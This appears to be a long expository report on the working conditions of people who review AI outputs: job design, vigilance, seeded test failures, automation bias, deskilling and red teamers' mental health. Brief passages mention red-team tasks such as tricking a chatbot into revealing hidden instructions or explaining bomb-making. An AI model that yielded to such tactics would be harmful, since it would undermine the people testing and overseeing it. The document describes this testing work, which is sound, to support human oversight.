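| Relational | Contact with the people affected | Encouraging comments that the reviewer adds to a grade |
| Relational | Relationship to the AI | A human-like AI to discuss decisions with, at the risk of more bias |
| Tolerable | A manageable load | Figures that show where checking is worth the time |
| Tolerable | No conflict between roles | The reviewer can ask the AI to regrade, but doesn't grade herself |

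They call these considerations rather than rules because improving one can make another worse. A reviewer who feels close to the students may take on more than she can manage. If the screen shows how many answers she hasn't checked, she may try to check them all. One group liked choosing when to make corrections but gave this up to keep the job distinct from grading.

The workshops provide suggestive evidence at best. Twelve people spent twenty minutes on the task, and nobody ever worked with the interfaces they drew. The considerations also draw heavily on the theory. The study of the tutors was a better test because the tutors had to do the work every week, whether they liked it or not.

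### Eight tutors over three months

The tutors' assistant was a chatbot that helped 159 students with the weekly exercises in a statistics course. Each week the tutors read anonymised logs of at least five conversations and wrote down how the assistant should have behaved. One researcher sat in on twelve weekly staff meetings without joining the discussion. The researchers also held workshops after six and twelve weeks and handed out four questionnaires over the semester. None of them helped run the course, which presumably made it easier to complain.

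By the sixth week, the tutors were complaining that the work was tiring, boring and tedious, although they had plenty of freedom in how they did it and the load was manageable. They disliked the repetition, didn't know exactly what the assistant should do, and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. One tutor said that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. The review work came up less and less in the weekly meetings.

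In week nine the researchers introduced six changes at once.

| Change | Purpose | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | More variety and control, a lighter load | Seven of the eight tutors valued being able to choose. The work still felt repetitive. |
| A page where tutors share a conversation and comment on it | Contact with peers | Tutors posted interesting or funny cases, and one described a sense of community. |
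| An inbox with comments on the tutor's own reviews | Mastery | Tutors valued the comments but wanted them sooner and more often. |
| A way to save conversations for later | Control over timing, a lighter load | Tutors said little about it. One used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues. |
| Messages from tutor to student | Contact with students | It created little contact, because students were anonymous and couldn't reply. Some tutors used it to correct particular mistakes, which made their effect clearer. |
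| New instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' comments so far | More variety, and a visible effect | Tutors saw the purpose of the work more clearly, but wanted such updates continually. |

The new instructions told the assistant mainly to keep its explanations of context short and to give away less in its hints.

Ratings of mastery improved most clearly. Between weeks five and nine, only one tutor's rating had risen and some had fallen, although practice should make people feel more competent. After the changes, the ratings rose for seven tutors and stayed the same for the eighth. The tutors' ratings of stimulation spread further apart, so the new interface may have relieved boredom for some but not others.

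The results on contact with other people are harder to interpret. In the second workshop, the tutors praised the sharing page and admitted they had already been sharing anonymised conversations in private channels. Yet seven of the eight rated the review work as only as relational as before, or less so. Faas and colleagues suspect that the page made tutors notice how little contact the task offered, especially with students. That explanation fits what the tutors said, but eight questionnaires are too few to confirm it.

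In the second workshop, all eight tutors still questioned whether their comments mattered. Messaging a student was a partial workaround. One tutor used the messages to write criticism meant for the AI, presumably because they let him point to a specific sentence.

The tutors also contradicted each other, and sometimes themselves. One realised that he had criticised the assistant for opposite things in two conversations. A statistics tutor has to decide how much of the solution a hint may reveal, and nobody had told these tutors where the limit was. Faas and colleagues argue that better software can't solve this. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but someone responsible for the assistant has to decide what it should do. Otherwise, whoever is reading a given conversation has to decide.

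These findings come from eight tutors, seven of them men, on one course at one university, who used the new interface for only about three weeks. All six changes were introduced together, so we can't tell which of them raised the mastery ratings. There was also no comparison group, so the tutors might have felt more competent by the end anyway. Ratings of how tolerable the work was fell a little, which may only be because the tutors' own exams were approaching. The researchers claim only that they expect the problems to recur in similar jobs, where people read large numbers of AI conversations after they have ended.

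### A score for the whole job

The tutors had freedom and a bearable workload, but this was not enough, and an older theory may explain why. *Motivation through the Design of Work* (Hackman and Oldham, 1976) proposed that people are motivated from within when they experience their work as meaningful, feel responsible for its outcome and know its results. Skill variety, task identity (doing a whole piece of work with a visible outcome) and task significance (its effect on other people's lives) all make work more meaningful. Autonomy makes people feel responsible, and feedback lets them know the results. Task significance came into the model from Oldham's experience on an assembly line, where the work had neither variety nor identity but still felt meaningful because other people depended on it.

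Researchers ask workers to rate each characteristic from 1 to 7 and combine the ratings into a "motivating potential score". *Relating Voluntary Turnover with Job Characteristics, Satisfaction and Work Exhaustion* (2019), a study of Brazilian software developers, uses it in this form:

Score = ((skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3) × autonomy × feedback

Scores range from 1 to 343. The formula averages the first three ratings, so a high one can make up for a low one. It then multiplies that average by the ratings for autonomy and feedback, so high ratings elsewhere can't make up for a low rating on either.

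A hypothetical reviewer reads the conversations of a pharmacy's chatbot. She rates skill variety at 2 because she does much the same thing all day, and task identity at 3 because she sees single conversations and never the finished product. She rates task significance at 7 because a wrong dose could kill someone. She has some say in how she works, so she rates autonomy at 4, but nobody tells her what became of her reports, so she rates feedback at 1. The first three ratings, which measure meaningfulness, average 4. Multiplying that average by autonomy and feedback gives a score of 4 × 4 × 1 = 16.

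If her employer gave her more varied tasks and skill variety rose from 2 to 5, the average would rise to 5 and the score to 20. If the employer instead told her what happened to each report and feedback rose from 1 to 5, the score would be 4 × 4 × 5 = 80. Even if feedback rose by only three points, as variety did, the score would be 64.

These numbers look more exact than they are. When Yitzhak Fried and Gerald Ferris reviewed the research in 1987, they found "modest support" for the model overall. They also found that adding up the five ratings predicted how people responded to their jobs at least as well as the multiplied score did. For the reviewer, the sum is 17 at first, 20 with more variety and 21 with better feedback, so feedback's large advantage over variety almost disappears. A 2007 meta-analysis by Stephen Humphrey, Jennifer Nahrgang and Frederick Morgeson added social characteristics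 and working conditions, which the score leaves out, and found that some of these were also strongly related to how people fared at work.

The result of the multiplication also depends on where the scale starts. If the same reviewer used a scale from 0 to 6, every rating would drop by one point, even though the job hadn't changed. Her feedback rating would be 0, and so would her score, however varied her work was. An employer shouldn't expect better feedback to increase motivation fivefold. The score is more useful for finding the weakest part of a job. It would have done this correctly for the tutors, who complained far more about not seeing the effects of their work than about a lack of freedom.

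Hackman and Oldham also expected people to differ in how well they respond to complex, challenging work. Some contract raters may prefer a predictable task with clear instructions, so it is worth asking them before enriching the task.

### When accuracy and meaning conflict

More choice for the reviewer doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of flights that ran into trouble, such as a low battery or strong wind, and had seven seconds after each to choose an action. The screen displayed six actions, including flying higher and landing immediately. Depending on their group, participants could select all six, four, two or one of them, and the AI greyed out the rest. The right action was always available except in the last flight, which crashed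 whatever the participant did.

People with a single selectable action made better and faster decisions, as expected, since their only possible mistake was not pressing the button. They also felt less autonomous than every other group and rated the task as less meaningful than people with two or six actions did, though the difference from the group with four was not statistically significant. Between the first and last flight, the single-action group's ratings of meaningfulness fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, while the other groups' ratings held steady or rose slightly. Part of that drop may be due to the unavoidable crash, but the gap had already widened by the ninth flight.

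Among participants who had a real choice, each additional point of perceived autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more correct decisions. Faas and colleagues see this as a sign that autonomy helps performance. But success may also have made participants feel more in control, because they learned whether they had saved the drone before they rated their autonomy. Participants who found the task more meaningful decided more slowly, but not more accurately.

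The experiment makes restriction look better than it would be in practice, because the AI was never wrong until the last flight. When a real system greys out the correct action, the reviewer can't correct the error. The participants were also amateurs who spent about ten minutes on the task itself. Every video included an emergency, whereas a real overseer mostly watches uneventful flights.

Two options were about as good for autonomy and meaning as six, which is the most useful result for a designer. Software could therefore rule out clearly bad actions without making the overseer feel superfluous. Faas and colleagues point out that an employer could abuse this by offering choices that make no practical difference just to keep people content. Sterz and colleagues warn about such pseudo-options.

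A reviewer with only one button can't act on their own judgment, yet may still have to answer for the result. Shadan Sadeghian and colleagues (2024) studied how such arrangements affect meaning and accountability. According to the summary in *The New Social Image* (2026), a job becomes more meaningful when the AI acts as a teammate and less so when it acts as a superior, and keeping it meaningful requires balancing the person's autonomy and accountability. One grader in the workshops similarly said that somebody had to be responsible for a student's grade, and it couldn't be the AI. If he is right, the person responsible also needs enough freedom to give a different grade from the AI's.

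Managers will sometimes have to choose between a better result and more enjoyable work for their staff. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people to play a manager who assigns tasks either to a person or to an AI. The participants knew how accurate each would be and how much the person would enjoy the task compared with other work. On average, they would give up one point of accuracy if the worker gained 3.5 points of enjoyment. They gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant task than to giving someone a pleasant one. When the stakes were high, they wanted about six points of enjoyment for each point of accuracy, compared with three when the stakes were low.

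Collins and colleagues didn't study reviewers, and enjoying a task isn't the same as finding it meaningful. Still, safety review is high-stakes work, so managers with these preferences would care least about the experience of the people who check AI systems. Reviewers' enjoyment may count for even less if managers leave the assignment to a language model, since 11 of the 21 models that Collins and colleagues tested gave enjoyment practically no weight when the stakes were high.

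In this experiment, the manager saw accuracy on the screen as a fixed number. But a reviewer's accuracy can fall as she gets bored, so a manager who sacrifices her experience for a better result this month may lose that result too.

Some other conflicts are specific to reviewing. The tutors used the filter to find the most stimulating conversations, but these aren't necessarily the ones where the assistant does the most harm. Several also enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, such as how to help their own students. This gave them a reason to read the logs that didn't depend on anyone acting on their comments. But Faas and colleagues warn that a reviewer who learns the subject from the system may adopt its judgments and so become less able to notice when it is wrong.

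### A procedure for designing the task

For example, the pharmacy reviewer's employer could begin by describing her job as it is now. *Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler, 2025) describes high, medium and low levels of each characteristic of a job that involves AI. Task identity is high when a person plans, prepares, carries out and follows up a complete task, and low when she performs isolated actions without seeing where they fit in. Nobody has yet validated these descriptions, but they are easier to discuss with a reviewer than a number from 1 to 7.

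Next, the person responsible for the chatbot should write down what it ought to do and which mistakes matter most, for example that wrong doses and missing warnings are worse than clumsy wording. Two reviewers can then judge the same thirty conversations separately. Where they disagree, the person responsible decides and adds the case to the written standard. If the reviewer's job is to catch failures rather than approve every answer, the screen should have a button for reporting a problem but none for accepting an answer. Contract raters need the written standard most, because they often can't ask anyone what a guideline means.

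Reviewers should be able to choose cases, within limits. The pharmacy could assign a random fifth of the reviewer's conversations, as a check on the automated monitor, and let her choose the rest from conversations that software has flagged as risky. She might spend one day on questions about pregnancy and the next on children's doses. The tutors proposed grouping similar conversations and commenting once on each group, so that the reviewer wouldn't have to write the same remark twenty times. But if the software puts a dangerous conversation in a harmless group, the reviewer may not read it closely.

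Then the employer has to show her what each finding changed. A feedback loop is the path by which a reviewer's finding changes the system and the reviewer learns that it did. Both halves are necessary. An engineer who quietly repairs every fault she reports makes the chatbot safer but leaves her as uncertain as the tutors were. In practice the loop could work like this:

1. The reviewer reports that the chatbot recommended double the safe dose of a painkiller for a child.
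2. A named engineer receives the report and has to answer within, say, two weeks. The answer can be that the team has changed the system, that it won't and why, or that it needs more time.
3. After a change, the engineer runs the same conversation again, along with a few variations.
4. The reviewer sees the old answer next to the new one and can object if the problem remains.

The feedback loop can be slow, since a hospital or pharmacy will often have an even better reason than the tutors' lecturer to check comments before acting on them. But the employer can tell reviewers when the next update is due and which of their findings it will include. A refusal with reasons is also feedback, because the reviewer learns either that she misunderstood the standard or that someone has accepted the risk. If management ignores the findings, a tracking system won't help. The solution then depends on the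 reviewer's authority, which a later section discusses.

The same loop suits other testers with small changes. A red teamer can attack the repaired system again, which shows her whether the repair worked and gives her a new problem. An evaluator whose tests find nothing needs to know which decision relied on the result. Raters who work through a vendor may not know which product they are improving, but the AI company could still send them a monthly list of the kinds of failure they found and what it did about them.

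Contact with peers is easy to arrange. A shared page for strange cases and an hour a week to discuss disagreements would cover most of what the tutors asked for. It makes sense for reviewers to record their own judgment before they see a colleague's, so that the discussion doesn't replace independent checking. A chatty AI colleague, which some of the graders wanted, is a weaker substitute for human contact. *The New Social Image* cites 2023 research in which people valued support from human coworkers more than support from AI.

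Contact with the people affected takes more care. The pharmacy's reviewer could talk regularly with the pharmacists who handle customers' complaints, or hear what happened in a few cases where her report led to a correction. Direct access to customers would let her see more of their private medical questions, a problem Faas and colleagues also noticed with messages to students. Anonymised accounts, or meetings with customers who volunteer, would avoid most of this problem.

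Finally, the employer needs to watch for signs that the design is failing:

- Reviewers pick mainly short or easy conversations.
- Their comments get shorter, or they report the same fault every week.
- Two reviewers regularly reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of case.
- Nobody mentions the review work in meetings any more.
- People find ways around the system. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers who had to enter data into an AI system and pass on its decisions. Some began to manipulate the data to regain influence over the outcome.

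If the employer gives reviewers a questionnaire, it should ask them whether their work has an effect and how they know, not only whether they like it. In the drone experiment, people with a single option found the task less meaningful, even though the groups didn't differ in how much fun they had. The employer can't tell from reviewers' answers whether they catch failures. Measuring that requires placing known failures among the real cases, as the next section explains.

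Workarounds are worth examining before anyone forbids them. The tutors who swapped conversations in private channels were handling students' data outside the official system, which is a risk even without names. But they had also found that they needed colleagues to talk to, weeks before the researchers built a page for it.

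## Keeping reviewers attentive and skilled

Even in a well-designed review job, reviewers spend most of the day on outputs with nothing wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, first with radar operators and later with pilots, airport screeners and radiologists. They have repeatedly found that attention slips, even among trained, motivated people.

### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

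Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants and cockpits. Engineers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave her the tasks they couldn't automate, including noticing when the automation goes wrong. Like the agency staff Green describes, she has to check a machine that is supposed to decide better than she does. She can't follow its calculations in real time, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And because the system seldom fails, she gets little practice in the skills she needs when it does. Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might therefore need the greatest investment in training. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy figures without taking them in.

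Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail in obvious ways. Chatbot errors are rarely obvious to reviewers, because a wrong dose in a language model's answer usually reads as fluently as a right one.

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth ran the best-known experiment on long watches to find out why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second, and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump, about twelve times every half-hour. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge concluded from such work that nobody can stay effective for more than about half an hour when watching a source on which very little happens.

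Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reviewed studies of workload, brain activity and stress, and concluded that such tasks are demanding. Researchers had long assumed that they were too easy and that people's minds idled. Grier et al. (2003) also describe a substantial workload and high stress. The dispute isn't over, and Helton and Russell (2015) still contrast "under-load" theories, which attribute lapses in attention to monotony, with "over-load" theories, which attribute them to depleted mental resources. If monotony is the cause, as the bored tutors would probably say, reviewers need more interesting cases, but if the work is exhausting, they need breaks.

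Mackworth's result applies most directly to live oversight, such as watching a software agent that may delete a file while the reviewer looks away. A reviewer who reads logs of past conversations can take as long as she likes over each one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Research on rare targets is a closer match for people who read logs.

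### When failures are rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in an artificial version of airport baggage screening. Making the targets rarer did not make them harder to see, but participants missed 7% of them when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

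People seem to adapt to rare targets by giving up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews eye-tracking studies showing that searchers look at fewer objects and answer "no target" faster when targets are rare. They also raise fewer false alarms. This habit is sensible if a miss does no more harm than a false alarm, but bad when the target is a bomb or a tumour.

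Other researchers have repeated the result with mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards, and trained radiologists and airport officers show the effect too. There are exceptions. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which even novices didn't show it, perhaps because their task was fairly easy.

All these repeat experiments used pictures, so applying the result to chatbot conversations is an analogy. It seems reasonable, because a reader who expects to find nothing can skim a long conversation just as a screener can stop searching a bag early. But whether an answer is a failure is less clear-cut than whether a bag contains a gun. Reviewers often disagree about it, and the experiments don't cover that source of error.

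### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a known failure that an employer places among real cases to check whether reviewers catch it. Airports already use seeded cases. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system required in many countries. It inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system immediately displays a message saying it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must attend remedial training.

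Seeding might also improve detection, because it makes failures less rare. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback on accuracy. These bursts also led to more false alarms.

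Becker and colleagues tried scattering the extra targets instead. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L shapes in 250 displays, a tenth of which had a T. In another round they added 50 displays with feedback. Half the students got these in a single burst, with a T in every second one. The other half got them scattered among the ordinary displays, with a T in all 50. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

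Later experiments in the same paper show that when students had to look for both T and O, the benefit was limited by how often each letter appeared in the added displays. Eye tracking showed that students were quicker to look at shapes that resembled the letter they had practised on, but didn't inspect more shapes than before. The feedback also seemed to matter less than the impression that targets had become common.

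Seeding test cases may not be the best use of an employer's money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in a breast-screening task, seeding did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

Seeds are more clearly useful for measuring detection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer reads 1,000 outputs a day, of which one is a real failure. Her employer adds 19 seeded failures, so that 20 of 1,019 outputs, or about 2%, are now failures. In a five-day week she finds 71 of the 95 seeds:

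Detection rate = 71 / 95 = 0.747, or about 75%

Standard error = √(0.747 × 0.253 / 95) = 0.0446

95% interval = 0.747 ± 1.96 × 0.0446, or about 66% to 83%

If she is as good at finding real failures as seeded ones, she catches three or four of the five real failures in that week's work. Without the seeded failures, her employer would know only that she had reported, say, four failures, not whether she had missed one or ten.

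The seeds probably won't make her much more alert. Failures are still very rare at 2%, while the share of displays with a target rose from 10% to 25% in Becker and colleagues' scattered condition. Her employer would need more than 300 seeds a day to reach that level. But seeds do give her feedback on her skill, which she would otherwise hardly get. They can't make an unnecessary job worthwhile, because finding a planted failure protects nobody.

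Seeding can also damage trust. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. A reviewer who doesn't know about the seeds could conclude that the chatbot is twenty times worse than it is, and could feel tricked when she learns about them. Her employer should tell her about the seeding in advance, and the software should identify each seed as soon as she decides on it. The software should also keep her reports on seeds away from the engineers, who might otherwise spend a day trying to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

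Reviewers may learn to recognise seeded failures. If all the seeds come from one template, a high score shows only that the reviewer knows the template. Becker and colleagues' experiment with two letters also suggests that practice on planted overdoses may make a reviewer better at spotting overdoses but no better at spotting missing warnings. Seeds should therefore come from varied real failures, look like ordinary outputs, and change often. Red teamers could supply new ones. Seeds can't include failures that nobody has thought of, so even a good score doesn't cover some of the failures an employer most needs a person to notice.

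A manager may also be tempted to punish people for low scores. Airport screening shows how easily a measurement becomes a pass mark. A reviewer whose true detection rate is 75% would score below 70% in about one week in eight by chance. If her job depended on the score, she could protect herself by reporting everything doubtful. Wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless outputs would produce about 20 false reports a day, compared with at most one real one. The employer should also count false alarms, judge individuals only over several months, and use weekly figures to find out which failures the team tends to miss.

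### Relying on the AI and losing skill

Reviewers often work with an automated monitor that flags suspicious outputs. This helps, but they may stop looking at the outputs it doesn't flag. This is another example of automation bias, which researchers have studied in people working with AI. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two gastroenterologists, cite an eye-tracking study of doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. When AI marked possible polyps (growths on the bowel wall), the doctors' eyes moved less over the image and they mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. In a similar experiment on mammograms, readers detected less when they expected AI support. This would be a serious failing in someone who reviews AI systems, because her employer needs her mostly to catch the failures that the monitor misses.

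A harder question is whether people who get used to such help become worse without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps in late 2021. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned, by date, to be done with or without AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the tool.

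The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, the rate in 648 examinations without AI was 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, still no higher than before its introduction. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

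There are good reasons not to conclude that AI caused the drop:

- The doctors were busier. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that fatigue or time pressure could explain the result.
- The patients differed. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop, but they couldn't adjust for everything.
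- The two centres with the highest rates beforehand fell furthest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.
- Three months is a very short time in which to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years. Osmani thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. If a tool reliably finds polyps, doctors practise that part less and focus on other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital doesn't preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

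A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations at first, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after its removal. Less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for which doctor did each examination, the researchers found that the less experienced doctors kept almost none of their gain once the AI was removed.

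The results may be compatible. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether by the final phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the tool is gone. But their trial was too small to rule out a modest lasting decline, and several of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the final phase. The studies give more reason to worry about inattention on days without the tool than about permanent loss of skill. Someone reviewing AI systems who has flags for only some of her cases is in much the same position as the Polish doctors.

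### More outputs than people can read

Reviews can get worse when there is too much to review, even if every reviewer is skilled. The best evidence comes from programmers, who usually check one another's changes before they go into a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. It uses records of 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of the changes as written by AI.

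The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention and met the extra demand with quick approvals. However, a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to say. Changes labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. This suggests that the problem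 was volume rather than carelessness towards AI code in particular.

There were no obvious signs of damage. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The company accepted 85% of proposed changes, compared with 91% before, which He and colleagues regard as nearly flat. One possible explanation is that many of the lost reviews had added little, in which case the loss of useful scrutiny was smaller than it looks in the table. But the measures wouldn't pick up security holes, outages or code that nobody understands any more, which can take years to surface. He and colleagues say only that they found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. They studied one company with generous AI budgets and had no comparison company to show what would have happened without the target.

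### Choosing hours, practice and volume

Laboratory evidence supports limiting an unbroken watch in live monitoring to about half an hour, although that evidence comes from people watching dials and applies to AI agents only by analogy. Automatic alarms should also do most of the watching, as Bainbridge recommended. There is no comparable limit for people who read stored conversations, but an employer could look for one by comparing how many seeds the team catches at different hours of the day. One reviewer with 19 seeds a day sees only two or three an hour, so the comparison needs data from several people over some months.

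Rotation rests on inference. Switching from live monitoring to writing reports or discussing disputed cases gives a reviewer both variety and a rest from watching, so it should help whether monotony or exhaustion is the cause. None of the experiments described here tested it. (Rotation away from distressing material serves a different purpose, which the next section covers.)

The case for unaided practice also rests mostly on analogy. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off, and to record performance separately with and without it. Neither proposal is backed by a trial showing that it preserves skill, and the evidence that skills are lost is disputed. But having a reviewer judge 20 conversations a day before she sees the monitor's flags takes little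 extra effort, and her answers will also help show what the monitor misses. Newcomers have the most to gain. Bainbridge worried that operators who had once run a plant by hand were relying on skills that their successors would never acquire, and the same could happen to reviewers if employers automate the junior jobs in which people learn to judge cases for themselves.

He and colleagues' study of reviewers provides some direct support for caps on volume, but it is observational and doesn't show where the cap should be. The reviewer with 1,000 outputs a day has less than half a minute for each. Her employer could give her 500 a day for a couple of months and see whether she finds a larger share of the seeds. The proportion of seeds should stay the same, because raising it might improve detection by itself. If she does much better with 500, the employer can hire a second reviewer or decide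 openly which outputs nobody will read. He and colleagues likewise advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to keep track of what people no longer check.

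## Protecting the health of red teamers and evaluators

Limiting how many outputs a reviewer checks each day protects her judgment, and it may also protect her health if many of them are about suicide or child abuse. Red teamers face an extra difficulty because they help create the material that upsets them. Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities may never see anything gruesome, but some believe that a mistake at work could lead to many deaths. An employer needs to know which of these problems its staff have, because blurring pictures won't help someone who can't stop thinking about a catastrophe.

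### Taking part in the harm

Unlike a content moderator, who reviews posts that other people have written, a red teamer has to imagine what a racist or a stalker would want from a chatbot, ask for it convincingly, read the answer, record how harmful it is, and repeat the process. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this interactional labour because the tester plays a part and creates the harmful exchange with the model.

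To play a member of a hate group, a red teamer may first have to study the group and learn how its members behave, as Gillespie and colleagues point out. She may also play someone vulnerable, such as a user with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice.

The main worry is moral injury, which means lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. The psychologist Brett Litz and colleagues described it in war veterans. Content moderators may suffer from it too, since witnessing can be enough. Red teamers have an additional reason for guilt because they write the prompts that produce racist text, for example, while moderators remove posts they had no part in creating.

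Being good at the job may make the guilt worse. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who have done such testing, suggested a motto for red teams in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." A tester who believes this could conclude from a successful week that something is wrong with her. Gillespie and colleagues compare red teamers to undercover police officers, who break rules for a good cause and sometimes lose their sense of who they are.

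### From soldiers to people at a keyboard

Pendse and colleagues support their case with research on people who have done real harm. Several studies of US veterans found that those who had killed in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than those who hadn't, even after the researchers accounted for how much violence each had experienced. Researchers have also linked killing animals to slaughterhouse workers' PTSD symptoms, intrusive thoughts, and higher rates of depression and anxiety. Taking part in harm could therefore be worse for people than watching it. But unlike these soldiers and slaughterhouse workers, a red teamer who gets a chatbot to write a threat hasn't hurt anyone.

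Pendse and colleagues try to close this gap with Mel Slater and colleagues' virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. In Milgram's 1963 experiment, an experimenter told participants to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. Slater and colleagues replaced the learner with a computer-generated woman. Participants knew she wasn't real, yet their bodies and behaviour showed stress as they shocked her. Those who communicated with her only by text also showed stress, but less than those who could see and hear her.

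So knowing that a victim is artificial doesn't fully prevent distress. Pendse and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of "extended states of distress", but the results they describe are reactions to giving the shocks, from which we can learn little about whether the distress lasted. The effect was also weaker in the text-only version, which is most like testing a chatbot.

The comparison fits some red teaming tasks better than others. If a tester bullies a chatbot that is playing a frightened teenager, she has a virtual victim, much as Slater's participants did. If she persuades a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb, the conversation has no victim, though she may picture the people a bomb could hurt. If she tricks it into revealing its hidden instructions, she may have nothing to feel guilty about. None of the studies described here compares these tasks, but an employer should expect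 their risks to differ.

Actors are probably a better comparison than soldiers because actors, like red teamers, know that nobody gets hurt. Pendse and colleagues cite accounts of actors who played depressed or seriously ill patients for medical trainees and then began to have similar symptoms in daily life. Other actors had nightmares about their characters' traumas or mistook a character's thoughts for their own. These accounts show that a role can stay with someone, but not how often that happens. Actors also use their whole bodies and may repeat a part every night for months, while red teamers type and can switch between several characters in an afternoon.

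### What red teamers themselves report

The fullest direct evidence comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of people employed in content moderation, data labelling and red teaming. In the summer of 2023 the study surveyed 67 such workers and interviewed 22, and its findings were later discussed with 14 in two workshops. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red teaming, most of them alongside other content work. One workshop participant was a volunteer AI tester.

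Participants' symptoms were milder on average than the quotations in the study might suggest. They rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5, between "fair" and "good". Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale. But some participants were clearly suffering. One could no longer watch programmes or listen to stories that involved violence or danger to children, and another described the job as scarring their brain for money. Two reported that outside working hours they felt guilt and had intrusive thoughts about past decisions.

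The interviews provide some evidence that creating harmful material is different from viewing it. Zhang and colleagues found that the better someone was at red teaming a model, the worse they could feel about having made it produce harmful output. One red teamer liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have come up with them, which suggests that viewing the output wasn't the only problem.

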